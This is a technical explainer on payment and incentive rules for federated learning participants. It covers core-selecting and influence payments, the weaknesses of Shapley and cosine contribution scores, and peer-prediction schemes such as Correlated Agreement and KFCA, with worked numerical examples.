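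Ji and colleagues therefore relax the core by reducing every group's claim by an amount ε, as if the group had to pay ε to leave. In the example with 18 to share, ε = 2 is enough to make a division possible. Yan and Procaccia use the smallest ε for which a division exists, and the divisions it allows make up the "least core".

### Core-selecting payments and the profit from lying

A core-selecting payment is the one in the relaxed core that comes closest to the VCG-like payment. With a budget of 10, the three participants can't have 4 each, so they get 3.33. Underpaying them reopens the door to lying, but Ji and colleagues prove a limit on what a lie can earn:

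gain from lying ≤ VCG-like payment − payment made + ε

Both amounts are payments for honest data. In this example ε is zero, so a participant can gain at most 4 − 3.33 = 0.67 by lying.

The proof uses the group of all participants except i, which would do better by leaving if i received more than its VCG-like utility plus ε. The relaxed core rules this out, so a participant that lies gets at most the VCG-like utility of its lie plus ε. That utility is highest for honest data. An honest participant already receives this highest amount minus any underpayment, so it can gain at most the underpayment plus ε by lying.

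The rule therefore limits the profit from lying but does not eliminate it. The most profitable lie may earn less than the bound, but the bound leaves out any labelling costs that the liar saves. It also assumes that false data never raises expected accuracy. The proof uses the same ε for the honest and the dishonest case, although a lie can make the core empty and so increase ε. To be safe, the payer would have to use the largest ε that any lie could produce, which it is unlikely to know in advance.

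The formula that Ji and colleagues print for choosing the payments also needs care. It minimises the sum over participants of

(surplus − VCG-like surplus + ε)²

where a participant's surplus is its payment plus the gain that the server calculates for it. The server may choose ε as well as the surpluses. In the example with a budget of 20, paying everyone 4 with ε = 0 makes this sum zero, but so does paying everyone nothing with ε = 4. The payer can avoid the problem by first finding the smallest ε that works and then choosing the payments closest to the VCG-like ones.

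The core-selecting rule limits fines because it doesn't let a participant's surplus fall below zero. When participant i lowers the model's accuracy to 86%, the VCG-like rule fines it 8. Participant i gains only 6 from the model, so the core-selecting rule fines it at most 6.

The server also uses past surpluses as a measure of reputation and gives participants with larger surpluses more weight in the next average. This could reward bad data, because the server calculates i's gain from the data that i actually submitted. If i labels its digits at random and its own model scores 10%, it appears to gain 76 points from a shared model that scores 86%. After a fine of 8, its surplus is 68, compared with 16 if it had submitted honest data. Taken literally, the formula gives more weight to the random labels. Basing the weights on payments alone would avoid this.

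### Testing a sample of groups

An exact core payment needs the worth of every possible group. Ji and colleagues save some work by recombining the updates that participants have already sent, so nobody has to train again, but the server must still test every combination in every round. They therefore draw a random sample of groups and enforce the core conditions only for those. The method adapts a theorem by Yan and Procaccia, under which the required number of groups is proportional to

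(n + log(1/Δ)) / δ²

for n participants. Here δ is the share of groups that may still have a reason to leave, and Δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

With δ and Δ both at 0.3, and ignoring the constant of proportionality, the formula gives about 125 groups for ten participants and 236 for twenty, both far below the number of possible groups. A stricter guarantee requires many more. With δ and Δ both at 0.05, the formula gives about 5,200 groups for ten participants, five times as many as exist. Ji and colleagues used 0.5 for both when they tested truthfulness, which guarantees very little. They report that running time grows linearly with the number of participants instead of exponentially, though they estimated the times for more than ten participants.

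Sampling can also undo the limit on lying, because the proof of that limit relies on the n groups that each lack one participant, and a random sample may miss some of them. The server has to test these groups anyway to calculate the VCG-like payments, so it should add their conditions to the sample.

Ni and colleagues build each group one member at a time and stop when a new member adds little, or when the group already does almost as well as all the participants together. With sixteen participants, this cut the number of models from 65,534 to 97, or to 71 with looser limits. The method can miss data that is useful only in combination, because a participant who adds little to a pair might add a lot once a particular fourth member joins.

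The core may not detect bad data well. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, repeated Yan and Procaccia's experiments, which price single training examples instead of whole participants. The sampling worked as described, but the results were sensitive to the choice of accuracy score. When they added strong noise to a fifth of the examples, fewer than half of the noisy ones were in the lowest-priced fifth. A Shapley-based method did about as badly.

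### Influence payments

Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, in *Budget-bounded Incentives for Federated Learning*, start from the payer's budget. They pay for influence, meaning the amount by which a contribution lowers the model's loss on the test set:

payment = α × (loss without the contribution − loss with it)

The payer chooses one rate, α, for everyone, whereas in the VCG-like payment the rate depends on how many others use the model and how much they value it.

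If contributions arrive one after another, the payments add up to the payment rate, α, times the total fall in loss. If α is 1,000, reducing the loss from 0.5 to 0.2 costs 300, however many participants share the money. A payer who gains at least 1,000 from each unit of lower loss never pays more than the improvement is worth. Only the first participant to submit a given set of data is paid for it, because later copies don't reduce the loss further, whereas many peer-prediction rules would pay for every copy.

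A participant that honestly collects data already in the pool also earns nothing, even if it did as much work as the first contributor. New data also earns less as the pool grows, for the same reason that withheld data does less damage in a large pool. Suppose the loss is 100 divided by the number of examples. Adding 100 examples to a pool of 100 lowers the loss by 0.5, but adding 100 to a pool of 1,000 lowers it by only 0.009. Richardson and colleagues see this as an advantage because participants have no reason to hold data back in the hope of a better price.

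It also makes α hard to set. If 100 examples cost 10 to label, a rate of 20 covers the early participant's costs, but the late one needs a rate of 1,100. At that rate, the early participant receives 550 for work that cost 10. The payer spends about 1,000 in total to go from 100 to 1,100 examples, although labelling the additional 1,000 cost 100.

This matters for the paper's main theorem, which has two parts. At any positive rate, a participant's dominant strategy is either to be truthful or to drop out. At a high enough rate, it is to be truthful. So the payer can get honesty from those who stay at any positive rate, but may not be able to afford a rate that keeps enough participants.

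A participant who knows nothing about the true data or the payer's model has no reason to expect made-up data to raise or lower the loss, so it expects a payment of zero. The payer also deducts a tiny charge, which makes inventing data slightly worse than dropping out. Real data should lower the loss on average. This last assumption is close to Nix and Kantarcioglu's, but is recast as something that participants believe.

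Participants in federated learning usually know more than this. The server sends them the current model every round, and most people can recognise a 7. Someone who glances at each scan and labels 80% of them correctly could still help an early model, with much less effort than careful labelling. The theorem doesn't cover this person, because it allows only a choice between full effort and none. Richardson and colleagues say that extending the theorem to different levels of effort would require knowing the exact relation between effort and quality. They also exclude participants who want to damage the model.

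The analysis also covers the case where the payer has to get its test data from the participants. Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, but it can't be a dominant strategy if all the test data comes from participants, because if everyone else invents test data that follows the same false pattern, an honest participant would earn more by copying it. If the payer also has some trusted test data, honest reporting stays dominant as long as the share of false test data is below a limit. That limit is one half if true and false data affect their respective models equally. This result leaves out the cost of obtaining the data.

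Calculating the exact influence of each contribution would require retraining the model without it. Richardson and colleagues use a faster approximation, which follows the true value very closely in a linear regression but is less reliable for neural networks.

### Collecting a negative payment

All these rules require the payer to be able to collect money from a participant whose data makes the model worse. In the first example, a participant that submits wrong labels owes 8, which leaves it with a utility of −2. If the payer can't collect, the participant's utility rises to 6, because it still benefits from the 86% model. Honest data gives it 16 before costs, or 4 if correct labels cost 12. Since 4 is more than −2 but less than 6, the participant would be honest if the payer could collect the fine and would cheat otherwise.

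Setting negative payments to zero also lets participants earn money from measurement error. Suppose useless data is measured as worth +2 in half the rounds and −2 in the other half. Its payments should average zero, but if the payer ignores the negative results, they average 1 per round. A participant could therefore profit from submitting random updates, provided the updates did little enough damage to the model.

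Ji and colleagues add up payments over all rounds, so a bad round can cancel earlier earnings. This works for a hospital that participates for months and is paid at the end. A phone that joins for one round has no earnings to lose, so the payer would need a deposit or an enforceable contract to penalise it. Honest participants would have to accept the same terms, including those whose data happens to lower the score. In Nix's experiments, some honest participants received negative payments, and he notes that the payer would have to subsidise them to make joining worthwhile. A subsidy that everyone receives regardless of score keeps the penalty for bad data intact, but it adds to the payer's total cost, which the VCG-like rule already leaves uncapped.

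## Testing contribution payments with noise, deleted data and wrong labels

A contribution payment deters bad data only if bad data lowers the score that sets the pay. The proofs depend on this being true, at least on average. Experimenters can test this assumption by corrupting some of the data, training the model as usual and comparing the resulting scores or payments.

### One dishonest participant among five

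Ji and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on the VCG-like payment and their core-selecting payments. They set aside a tenth of the MNIST digits as the payer's test set and divided the rest among five participants. One participant added random noise to its images, deleted some or mislabelled some, while the other four stayed honest. Ji and colleagues trained three types of model (logistic regression and two kinds of neural network) for ten rounds each, and averaged the dishonest participant's total utility over ten repeats.

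Utility fell as the noise increased, apart from a slight rise at 10% noise. Wrong labels reduced utility more than noise or deletion did. Deletion probably did less damage because the participants' data was similar. If each participant began with 12,600 images, one participant deleting half of theirs removed only 10% of the pool, and the remaining images were much like the missing ones. Utility here excludes the cost of preparing data, so the results can't show whether the lost utility outweighs what the participant saves by preparing fewer images.

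Utility also combines pay with the model's value, but the two can be separated for the VCG-like payment, which depends on what the other four participants gain. If all five value accuracy equally and all gain from the shared model, each lost point of accuracy reduces the dishonest participant's own gain by one unit and its pay by four, so about four-fifths of the fall in utility is lost pay. The ratio is not fixed in this way for core-selecting payments.

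Changing one participant's data at a time is the right test for a Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't show what happens when several participants cheat. The conditions were also favourable because the test set was clean and the honest participants all had similar data, so none of them could be mistaken for a cheat.

### Shapley scores and random labels

The results were much less encouraging when Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) corrupted several participants' data at once in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*. They divided the CIFAR-10 photographs among five participants and replaced a larger share of each successive participant's labels with random ones, from none of the first's to all of the fifth's.

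They compared two scores. GTG approximates the Shapley value, saving computation by skipping rounds in which the model hardly improves and by testing only some of the orders in which participants could join. The other is based on cosine similarity, which measures whether a participant's update points in the same direction as the combined update. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. With plain averaging, the scores over ten runs were:

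| Share of labels randomised | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.189 |
| Cosine-based score | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.173 |

The highest GTG score went to the participant with 75% of its labels randomised. A payer splitting 10,000 according to these scores would pay an average of 2,030 for clean labels and 1,890 for completely random ones, a difference of 140. These payments varied by about 310 and 250 respectively from run to run. If they vary independently and follow a bell curve, the participant with random labels would earn more than the one with clean labels in over a third of runs. With the cosine-based score, the difference was 420 and the results hardly varied.

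Even the difference of 420 is between two participants in the same run, so the experiment didn't measure how much one participant's pay falls when it stops being honest.

The way scores are converted into shares of the money also affects the result. Raw contribution scores can be negative, so Pejo and colleagues add a constant to every score to remove negative values, then divide each by the total. Suppose five participants have raw scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and −1. Adding 1 to each gives 6, 5, 4, 3 and 0, so the top participant receives 33% of the money and the bottom one receives nothing. Adding 20 instead, perhaps to allow for a much worse score in another round, gives the top participant 22% and the bottom one 17%. Adding a larger constant therefore makes the payments more equal, which may be one reason why the GTG scores are all close to 0.2, though it wouldn't explain why they are in the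 wrong order.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give two sets of scores that rank three participants identically but lead to very different payments. The lowest-ranked participant receives $100 out of $10,000 if the scores are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, but $3,200 if they are 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35. Converting scores to shares also turns every fine into a small or zero payment. Because the shares always add up to 1, participants whose data all gets worse to the same degree may lose no pay.

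### When the server filters out bad updates

A server that expects attacks may replace the plain average with an aggregation rule that filters updates. Krum keeps only the update closest to its nearest neighbours. Zeno tests each update on trusted data and averages the ones that help most. Pejo and colleagues tried both rules with four honest participants and one that flipped its labels.

With plain averaging, GTG gave the label-flipper a score of 0.192, slightly higher than it gave one of the honest participants. With Zeno, the label-flipper received 0.210, the highest score in the group, but the differences were again well within the variation between runs.

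Filtering can hide a harmful update's effect from the contribution scores, because GTG builds the models it compares with the same aggregation rule the server uses. Suppose four honest participants reach an accuracy of 60%, and averaging in a label-flipper's update reduces this to 55%. The flipper's marginal contribution to that group is −5 percentage points. If the server filters out the update, accuracy is 60% with or without the flipper, so its contribution is 0. An honest participant whose update is also filtered out gets 0 too, so the scores give the payer no reason to pay the flipper less than that participant.

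The payer could use the filter to build the model it keeps and plain averaging to compute the scores. In this experiment that wouldn't have helped much, since GTG didn't reliably separate the flipper from the others under plain averaging either.

The cosine-based score ranked the flipper last under all three aggregation rules. But when Pejo and colleagues combined it with Krum in the test with increasingly random labels, the participant with 75% random labels scored highest, at 0.219, and the one with clean labels scored lowest, at 0.188. They suspect that Krum selects updates less reliably when nearly everyone's data is bad. The selection has a large effect on this score because Krum uses one participant's update as the combined update, so that participant's update matches it perfectly.

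Pejo and colleagues also varied the amount of data. Under GTG and plain averaging, a participant with 51% of the data scored 0.187 and one with 6% scored 0.198. They interpret the similar scores as a sign that GTG measures data quality more than quantity. However, GTG also gave similar scores when label quality ranged from perfect to random, so it may simply have failed to distinguish between the participants.

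The cosine-based score gave the same two participants 0.556 and 0.054, close to their shares of the data. The weighting probably explains part of this. The server compares the larger participant's update with an average, and that update makes up half of the average, so a participant might raise its score just by overstating how many images it has.

### Random updates that earn more as training goes on

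In *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (November 2026), Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues found a serious problem with cosine scores. They simulated 30 participants with non-IID portions of MNIST. Five did no real training during the rounds they were paid for: two returned updates of zero, two returned random numbers and one re-sent old updates. The noise was in the updates, not the images. In each of 20 rounds, the server picked ten participants and scored each by the cosine similarity between its update and the average update, counting negative values as zero.

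With pay proportional to the score, the five dishonest participants made up 16.67% of the group but received 10.27% of the money, averaged over three runs. The rule seems to have worked reasonably well against the five as a whole, but two of them sent updates of zero, which score zero and earn nothing. The other three must therefore have shared the whole 10.27%, or about 3.4% each. An average honest participant, who had to train a model, received about 3.6%.

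Random numbers should score close to zero, since they have almost nothing in common with anyone else's update. But the average of ten updates includes a tenth of the random one, and the random update matches that part of the average perfectly. Sendros and colleagues show that its score is therefore about

cosine similarity ≈ length of the random update / (10 × length of the average update)

where an update's length measures how far it would move the model's parameters overall. The random updates kept a length of about 2.1 throughout training. The average update shrank as the model had less left to learn, from 1.73 in round 2 to 0.31 in round 18. The formula predicts that the similarity will rise from 0.12 to 0.68 between those rounds, which is almost exactly what Sendros and colleagues measured. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average honest score in one run fell from 72 in the first five rounds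 to 28 in the last five.

They also tested a rule that paid the same amount to everyone who scored at least 50, which let participants prove cryptographically that they had passed without revealing their exact scores. The dishonest participants' share rose to 24.51%, and in one run participants who sent random numbers took all the money in the last four rounds. Honest participants with good data scored too low to qualify.

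A payer who sees every update can remove this bias by comparing each one with the average of the others. Honest participants with unusual data would still be at risk, because their updates may also point in a different direction from everyone else's.

Contrary to Pejo and colleagues, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues found that a Shapley score was better than cosine similarity at catching a participant with flipped labels. They used nine participants with similar data, one of whom flipped its labels, and counted how often each score ranked that participant last in ten runs. The Shapley score did so more often on both CIFAR-10 and images of skin lesions.

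The two studies calculated their scores differently, which may explain why their results disagree. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues' Shapley score tests every possible group of updates in each round, whereas GTG skips many of them. Their cosine similarity formula compares whole models instead of updates. Two models that start from the same parameters point in nearly the same direction even if their updates differ greatly, so a bad update is harder to spot. Their count also records only which participant came last, who may have earned almost as much as everyone else.

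### Different pay for the same honest data

A fair test of bad data also requires knowing how much pay varies when nobody cheats. In *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, Geimer, Fiz and State (2024) trained more than 20,000 federated models with only honest participants. They used four image collections, three or five participants and eight aggregation rules, and calculated Shapley scores round by round. Depending on the aggregation rule, some participants' shares differed by as much as half of the total reward.

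Geimer and colleagues judged the shares by comparing them with each participant's share of the data, which is reasonable here because everyone was honest and the datasets differed mainly in size. The researchers also checked whether the payer would have done better by paying everyone the same. The table gives the average squared error, multiplied by 100, for three participants sharing CIFAR-10, with two passes over the data per round.

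| Dataset sizes | Equal pay | Shapley, plain averaging | Shapley, Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal | 16.67 | 3.71 | 22.71 |
| Somewhat unequal | 2.15 | 0.86 | 7.14 |
| Nearly equal | 0.22 | 0.77 | 2.30 |

When the datasets were nearly equal in size, equal pay was more accurate than Shapley scores under any of the eight rules. A group of similar hospitals would therefore introduce errors by basing payments on these scores, which would be worthwhile only if the scores were good at detecting bad data. When sizes were very unequal, Shapley scores with plain averaging were much better than equal pay. Pejo and colleagues found no such relation between GTG scores and the quantity of data, but their participants also held different mixtures of classes, so a small dataset could contain something the others lacked.

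Averaging over many training runs makes the shares more stable. *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) has the server pick one of five aggregation rules at random in each round, and averages the shares from 30 runs. When participants held nearly equal portions of CIFAR-10, a participant's share typically varied by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points from run to run. It varied by 5.4 to 6.7 points between eight fixed aggregation rules.

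Some of this improvement must come from the choice of rules, because the eight include Krum and the random mixture doesn't. The method also requires thirty training runs, which means thirty times the work for every participant. A few hospitals might accept that for an important model, but phone users would not.

The payer also has to decide which rounds count. The first round starts from an untrained model, so its gain can dominate the total. For this reason, *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) left the first of ten rounds out of the scores. If a payer includes it, a participant could earn most of its money by being honest in that round and have little to lose afterwards.

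Pejo also found that the participants who most improved accuracy were often not those who most improved other qualities, such as the model's ability to handle noisy images. This makes the slight benefit of 10% noise in Ji and colleagues' test harder to interpret. If a model's users will take blurry photographs, the payer may want some noisy training data, but would undervalue it by testing only on clean images.

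### Honest participants with rare data

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Shapley Value fair?*, coined the term "maverick" for a participant that holds all or nearly all the examples of some class. For example, a specialist clinic might have the only scans of a rare disease. The model can't learn to recognise the disease without that clinic, but the clinic's Shapley score may be lower than average.

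Suppose one participant, a "maverick", has all the 7s and nothing else. Training on its data makes the model more likely to answer "7", and early on this can reduce accuracy on the other nine digits, which make up 90% of the test set. Huang and colleagues argue mathematically that a maverick's score starts below that of an average participant and later rises to about the same level, even if the maverick has more data. Their derivation uses several approximations and treats one important inequality as "highly likely", so this pattern may not always hold.

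They define a fair score as one that matches the participant's share of the data. By that standard, a participant could deserve more pay for adding useless examples. A later experiment by Yang, Jarin and colleagues (2024), in *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning*, provides better evidence of underpayment. They gave one of five participants all the examples of one MNIST digit. The model was more accurate with this participant than without it, yet the participant's average Shapley reward was considerably lower than the others'.

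Scoring each round separately may contribute to this. If the model learned to recognise 7s in earlier rounds, it will still recognise them without the maverick's latest update, so the maverick appears to add little. Retraining from the start without the maverick would show that the model never learns 7s. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues found that round-by-round Shapley scores ranked participants almost exactly as full retraining did, with correlations of 0.97 or higher. However, their data was less extreme, and classes could be spread over several participants.

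Yang and colleagues propose calculating a Shapley value for each class and giving more weight to classes that the model finds difficult:

weight of class c = exp((1 − accuracy on c) / T) / sum of the same expression over all classes

The payer chooses T, and a smaller value puts more weight on the difficult classes. Suppose the model recognises 40% of the 7s and 95% of every other digit. With T = 0.25, the 7s get half of the total weight instead of a tenth. If a maverick's update raises accuracy on 7s by 30 points and lowers it by 4 points on each of the other digits, ordinary accuracy falls by 0.6 points, but the weighted score rises by about 13 points.

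Yang and colleagues warn that attackers could pretend to be mavericks, and their formula suggests how. Accuracy on 7s is the share of real 7s that the model classifies correctly, so misclassifying other digits as 7s doesn't reduce it. A participant could label all its digits "7" to make the model predict "7" more often. Accuracy would rise on 7s and drop on classes with little weight, at least until it dropped far enough for the payer to increase their weight. The payer could limit this by also measuring how often the model's "7" predictions are correct.

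### How to test a payment rule

A payer can try out a rule before spending real money, using data whose quality it already knows.

1. Start with a group in which everyone is honest but the data differs. Include one participant with very little data, one with no 7s and one with nearly all the 7s. If the last of these earns less than its data costs to prepare, it may leave before anyone has cheated.

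2. Corrupt one participant's data in small steps and keep everything else the same, so that its pay can be compared with what it earned when honest. Test noise, wrong labels and deletion separately. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) includes a useful model for the first two, with ten MNIST participants in pairs. It flips 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the labels, and uses the same steps for noise in the images. Small steps matter because a careless labeller gets some labels wrong, not all of them. Pairs make it possible to check that equally good data earns equal pay. However, ten participants with 10,840 images each would need more images than MNIST contains, so some must share images, and this by itself lowers their marginal contributions. For deletion, the payer should try removing a whole class as well as removing images at random.

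3. Add more dishonest participants until they are a majority. In some runs they should all make the same mistake, such as labelling every 7 as a 1, and in others they should make different ones. The payer should look at payments in money as well as shares, since shares can stay the same while everyone's data gets worse.

4. Repeat each test often enough to measure the variation, using the aggregation rule and number of rounds planned for the real system. Confirming a difference as small as the 0.014 between clean and random labels under GTG would take more than 30 runs, if scores vary as much as they did for Pejo and colleagues. They did ten.

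5. Record pay separately from the value of the model, after any step that removes fines or converts scores to shares. Then compare the average loss of pay with the cost that the participant saves, and both with the variation in pay. If random labels save 50 and reduce average pay by 60, honesty is worth 10 more. But if pay also varies by 300 from run to run, random labels will bring in more money than honest ones about 44% of the time, and a participant that tries both is unlikely to notice that honesty is the better choice.

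## Paying for agreement with other participants when there is no test set

A payer without a test set can compare participants with one another. If five hospitals label the same scans and one keeps disagreeing with the rest, its labels are probably less accurate. Peer prediction bases payments on such comparisons.

Participants need something in common to report on. If the payer has unlabelled images, it can compare the labels that participants' trained models give them, as Liu and Wei (2020) describe in *Incentives for Federated Learning*. If there are no shared images, the payer can compare the participants' model updates parameter by parameter, as Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2021) do in *Data-Free Evaluation of User Contributions in Federated Learning*.

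### A bonus for matching and a penalty for matching by chance

A rule that pays only for agreement would reward participants who all answer "7" to everything. Multi-task peer prediction deals with this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose the payer has unlabelled scans, half of them 1s and half 7s, and participants A and B report a label for each. Once the reports are in, the payer picks "bonus" scans at random. For each one, A's score is

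score = [A and B give the bonus scan the same label] − [A's label for a second scan equals B's label for a third]

where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The second and third scans are unrelated, so a match between them is a coincidence.

If A and B each get 10% of labels wrong, independently of each other, they agree on a bonus scan 82% of the time (81% both right, 1% both wrong). They agree on unrelated scans half the time. A's expected score is the difference, 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. If A does no work and always answers "7", it matches B half the time on both the bonus scan and unrelated scans, so its expected score is zero. Random answers also earn zero on average. If B always answers "7" as well, they agree every time on both, and the score is again zero.

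Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed this rule for two labels in 2013. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended it to more labels and analysed it with a table called the delta matrix. Its entry for labels a and b is

Δ(a, b) = P(A finds a and B finds b on the same scan) − P(A finds a) × P(B finds b)

A positive entry means that the two labels occur together more often than chance would explain. In the example the matrix is:

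| | B finds 1 | B finds 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A finds 1 | 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16 | 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16 |
| A finds 7 | 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16 | 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16 |

A's expected score is the sum of the entries for which the two reports count as a match. When both participants are honest, that is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. If A always reports "7", its expected score is the sum of the right-hand column, which is zero. Every row and column of a delta matrix sums to zero, so a participant who ignores the scan earns nothing on average, however many labels there are.

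An honest participant's score averages 0.32, but it typically varies by about 0.14 with 20 bonus scans and about 0.02 with 1,000. If the payer can't collect negative payments, a participant who answers at random still earns an average of about 0.06 on 20 scans, a fifth of honest pay, so the payer should use many scans.

### Correlated Agreement and the participant who flips every label

When people easily confuse two labels, paying for exact matches can let participants earn more by misreporting together than by being honest. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of apes and monkeys. Suppose a set of photographs shows ten kinds of animal equally often, and participants recognise eight of them perfectly but can tell apes from monkeys only 60% of the time. Two honest participants earn about 0.80 each. If both call every ape or monkey an "ape", they each earn 0.88. Honesty is still a Nash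 equilibrium, because a participant who does this while the other stays honest earns slightly less than by being honest.

Shnayder and colleagues' remedy, Correlated Agreement, counts two labels as a match whenever their entry in the delta matrix is positive. "Ape" and "monkey" then match each other, honest participants earn 0.88, and merging the labels gains them nothing. The researchers prove that no combination of strategies has a higher expected score than everyone reporting honestly, and that strategies that ignore the images score strictly less. The guarantee allows ties, so a participant who calls every monkey an ape earns as much as one who tries to tell them apart.

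The payer needs to know which entries of the matrix are positive. If it doesn't know this in advance, it can estimate the matrix from the participants' reports, but then a participant who mislabels data may lose nothing. In an example from *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, A honestly reports 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. B has the same correct labels but flips them all and reports 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The estimated matrix has +0.25 for opposite labels and −0.25 for equal ones, so Correlated Agreement counts opposite labels as matches. B gets a bonus of 1 minus an average penalty of 0.5, so it earns 0.5, the same as if it had reported honestly.

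The paper presents this as a flaw in Correlated Agreement, but it comes from estimating the matrix from this pair's reports alone. B would get 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 if the payer already knew that equal labels should match, or estimated a single matrix from a large group in which nearly everyone was honest. Lv and colleagues estimate a separate matrix for every pair because participants with non-IID data may be correlated in different ways, which makes their method vulnerable to this problem. In a test where one of five participants reversed the signs of its update, their method failed to penalise it.

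Flipping every label earns the same payment as honest labelling and takes as much work, so a participant who only wants money has no reason to do it. But the scheme doesn't penalise a saboteur who does this, or a hospital that has accidentally swapped its codes for "tumour" and "no tumour".

### Paying only for exact matches

Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement (KFCA) goes back to scoring exact matches, with 1 for two equal reports and 0 for two different ones, and the payer doesn't estimate a matrix. The participant who flips every label now gets −0.5. Shnayder and colleagues had already analysed this score and proved its main guarantee in 2016. KFCA adapts it to federated learning, where its simplicity saves a lot of computation. Of its two versions, KFCA-D compares the labels that participants' models predict for shared images, and KFCA-QP compares the signs of their updates (whether each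 parameter went up or down).

With two equally common labels and independent errors, the expected score is

score = ½ × (1 − 2 × own error rate) × (1 − 2 × peer's error rate)

The table shows what a participant earns when its peers make errors 10% of the time.

| Own error rate | Matches with a peer | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.32 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.16 |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 0 |
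| 90% (10% errors, then every label flipped) | 18% | −0.32 |

Suppose careful work costs a participant 40 more than careless work and reduces their error rate from 30% to 10%. If their peers are careful, careful work raises their score by 0.16, so the payer must offer at least 40 / 0.16 = 250 per unit of score. But if their peers are careless, careful work raises the score only from 0.08 to 0.16, which is worth 20 at that rate, so everyone being careless is also a Nash equilibrium. The payer would have to double the rate to rule it out.

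Payment here depends on accuracy, and the score can't show why a participant is inaccurate. If a clinic that works carefully with an old scanner and a well-equipped hospital that rushes both get 30% wrong, both earn 0.16. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) acknowledges that rewarding effort can similarly disadvantage people with little time, few resources or little familiarity with the task.

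Liu and Wei prove that pay rises with accuracy when the two labels are equally common, errors are independent and reports are informative. This can fail when one label is rarer. If 10% of circuit boards are faulty, a participant who calls every board sound is right 90% of the time and earns nothing. One who catches every fault but also rejects 15% of the sound boards is right 86.5% of the time and earns about 0.15 if its peers are perfect. A payer who wants to find faults will probably prefer the second participant despite the lower accuracy.

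For KFCA-D, the table gives the trained models' error rates, which can be much lower than the share of wrong labels in the training data. If a fifth of a participant's labels are random mistakes, four out of five 7s still have the right label, and a model trained on thousands of them may classify new 7s well. The participant then loses little pay. It may lose even less by deleting half of a large dataset.

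The payer should also compute the predictions itself from the model each participant submits. If participants report their own predictions while secure aggregation hides their updates, one of them could report predictions from an honestly trained model and send a different update.

### When participants share their errors

KFCA's guarantee depends on what Shnayder and colleagues call a categorical world, in which finding one label makes every other label less likely than usual in a peer's report. The labels "ape" and "monkey" break this condition because people confuse them. Most of the grades that students gave each other in online courses broke it too. In 325,523 assessments covering 104 questions, Shnayder and colleagues found that the condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Grades have a natural order, so when one student gives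 a 4, another often gives a 5. Handwritten digits should cause less trouble. The payer can merge labels that people confuse, but then it no longer rewards anyone for telling them apart.

The calculations above also assume that participants make their mistakes independently, but in federated learning they all start the round from the same model. If that model classifies a badly written 7 as a 1, the models trained from it may all repeat the mistake, and the rule then pays participants for agreeing.

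A participant can exploit this by skipping training and reporting the received model's labels. Suppose the trained models agree with one another on 94% of the scans and with the received model on 93%. If the labels are balanced, training raises a participant's score from 0.43 to 0.44, which is unlikely to cover its cost. Shnayder and colleagues mention a similar objection from Gao and colleagues, who pointed out that people may do better by coordinating on an unintended source of information than by being honest. Gao and colleagues suggested checking a random sample of reports against the truth, which requires some labelled data, though perhaps only a little.

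A further problem with comparing updates is that the theory requires tasks to be alike, and here each parameter counts as a task. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) gives an example in which Correlated Agreement loses its guarantee because the tasks differ. In federated learning, a participant can compare the models it received in two successive rounds, see which parameters rose, and report the same directions again without training. Lv and colleagues defend their assumption with statistical tests that found no significant correlation or difference between two randomly chosen parameters, but this is very little evidence about the many thousands of others.

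Participants might also copy one another, particularly on a blockchain, a shared public ledger on which everyone can read the reports. In *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) propose that each participant first publish a short code computed from its report and a secret random number, then reveal the report and number only after enough others have published their codes. Anyone can then check that the report matches the code. This stops participants from copying reports once they are revealed, but they can still copy the model they all received.

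### The honest majority and the undetectable swap

KFCA's robustness proof covers the case where two labels are equally common and a share λ of participants flip every label. An honest participant's expected score is its usual score multiplied by (1 − 2λ), so it shrinks as more participants flip but stays positive as long as fewer than half do. With 10% errors, honest participants earn 0.32 when nobody flips, 0.19 when a fifth do and 0.06 when two-fifths do. They still earn more than the flippers, who lose money, but their earnings may not cover the cost of training.

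The limit of one half also assumes that the flippers start from labels no better than everyone else's. Liu and Wei allow for attackers as accurate as the best possible classifier. With balanced errors, their condition becomes

(1 − γ) / γ > (1 − 2 × best possible error rate) / (1 − 2 × honest error rate)

where γ is the share of attackers. If the best classifier makes no mistakes and honest participants are wrong 10% of the time, the limit falls from 50% to 44%. If they are wrong 30% of the time, it is 29%.

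A majority can also be wrong without colluding. Hospitals that use the same faulty labelling software will agree with each other, and the one hospital that corrects its labels will lose money for disagreeing.

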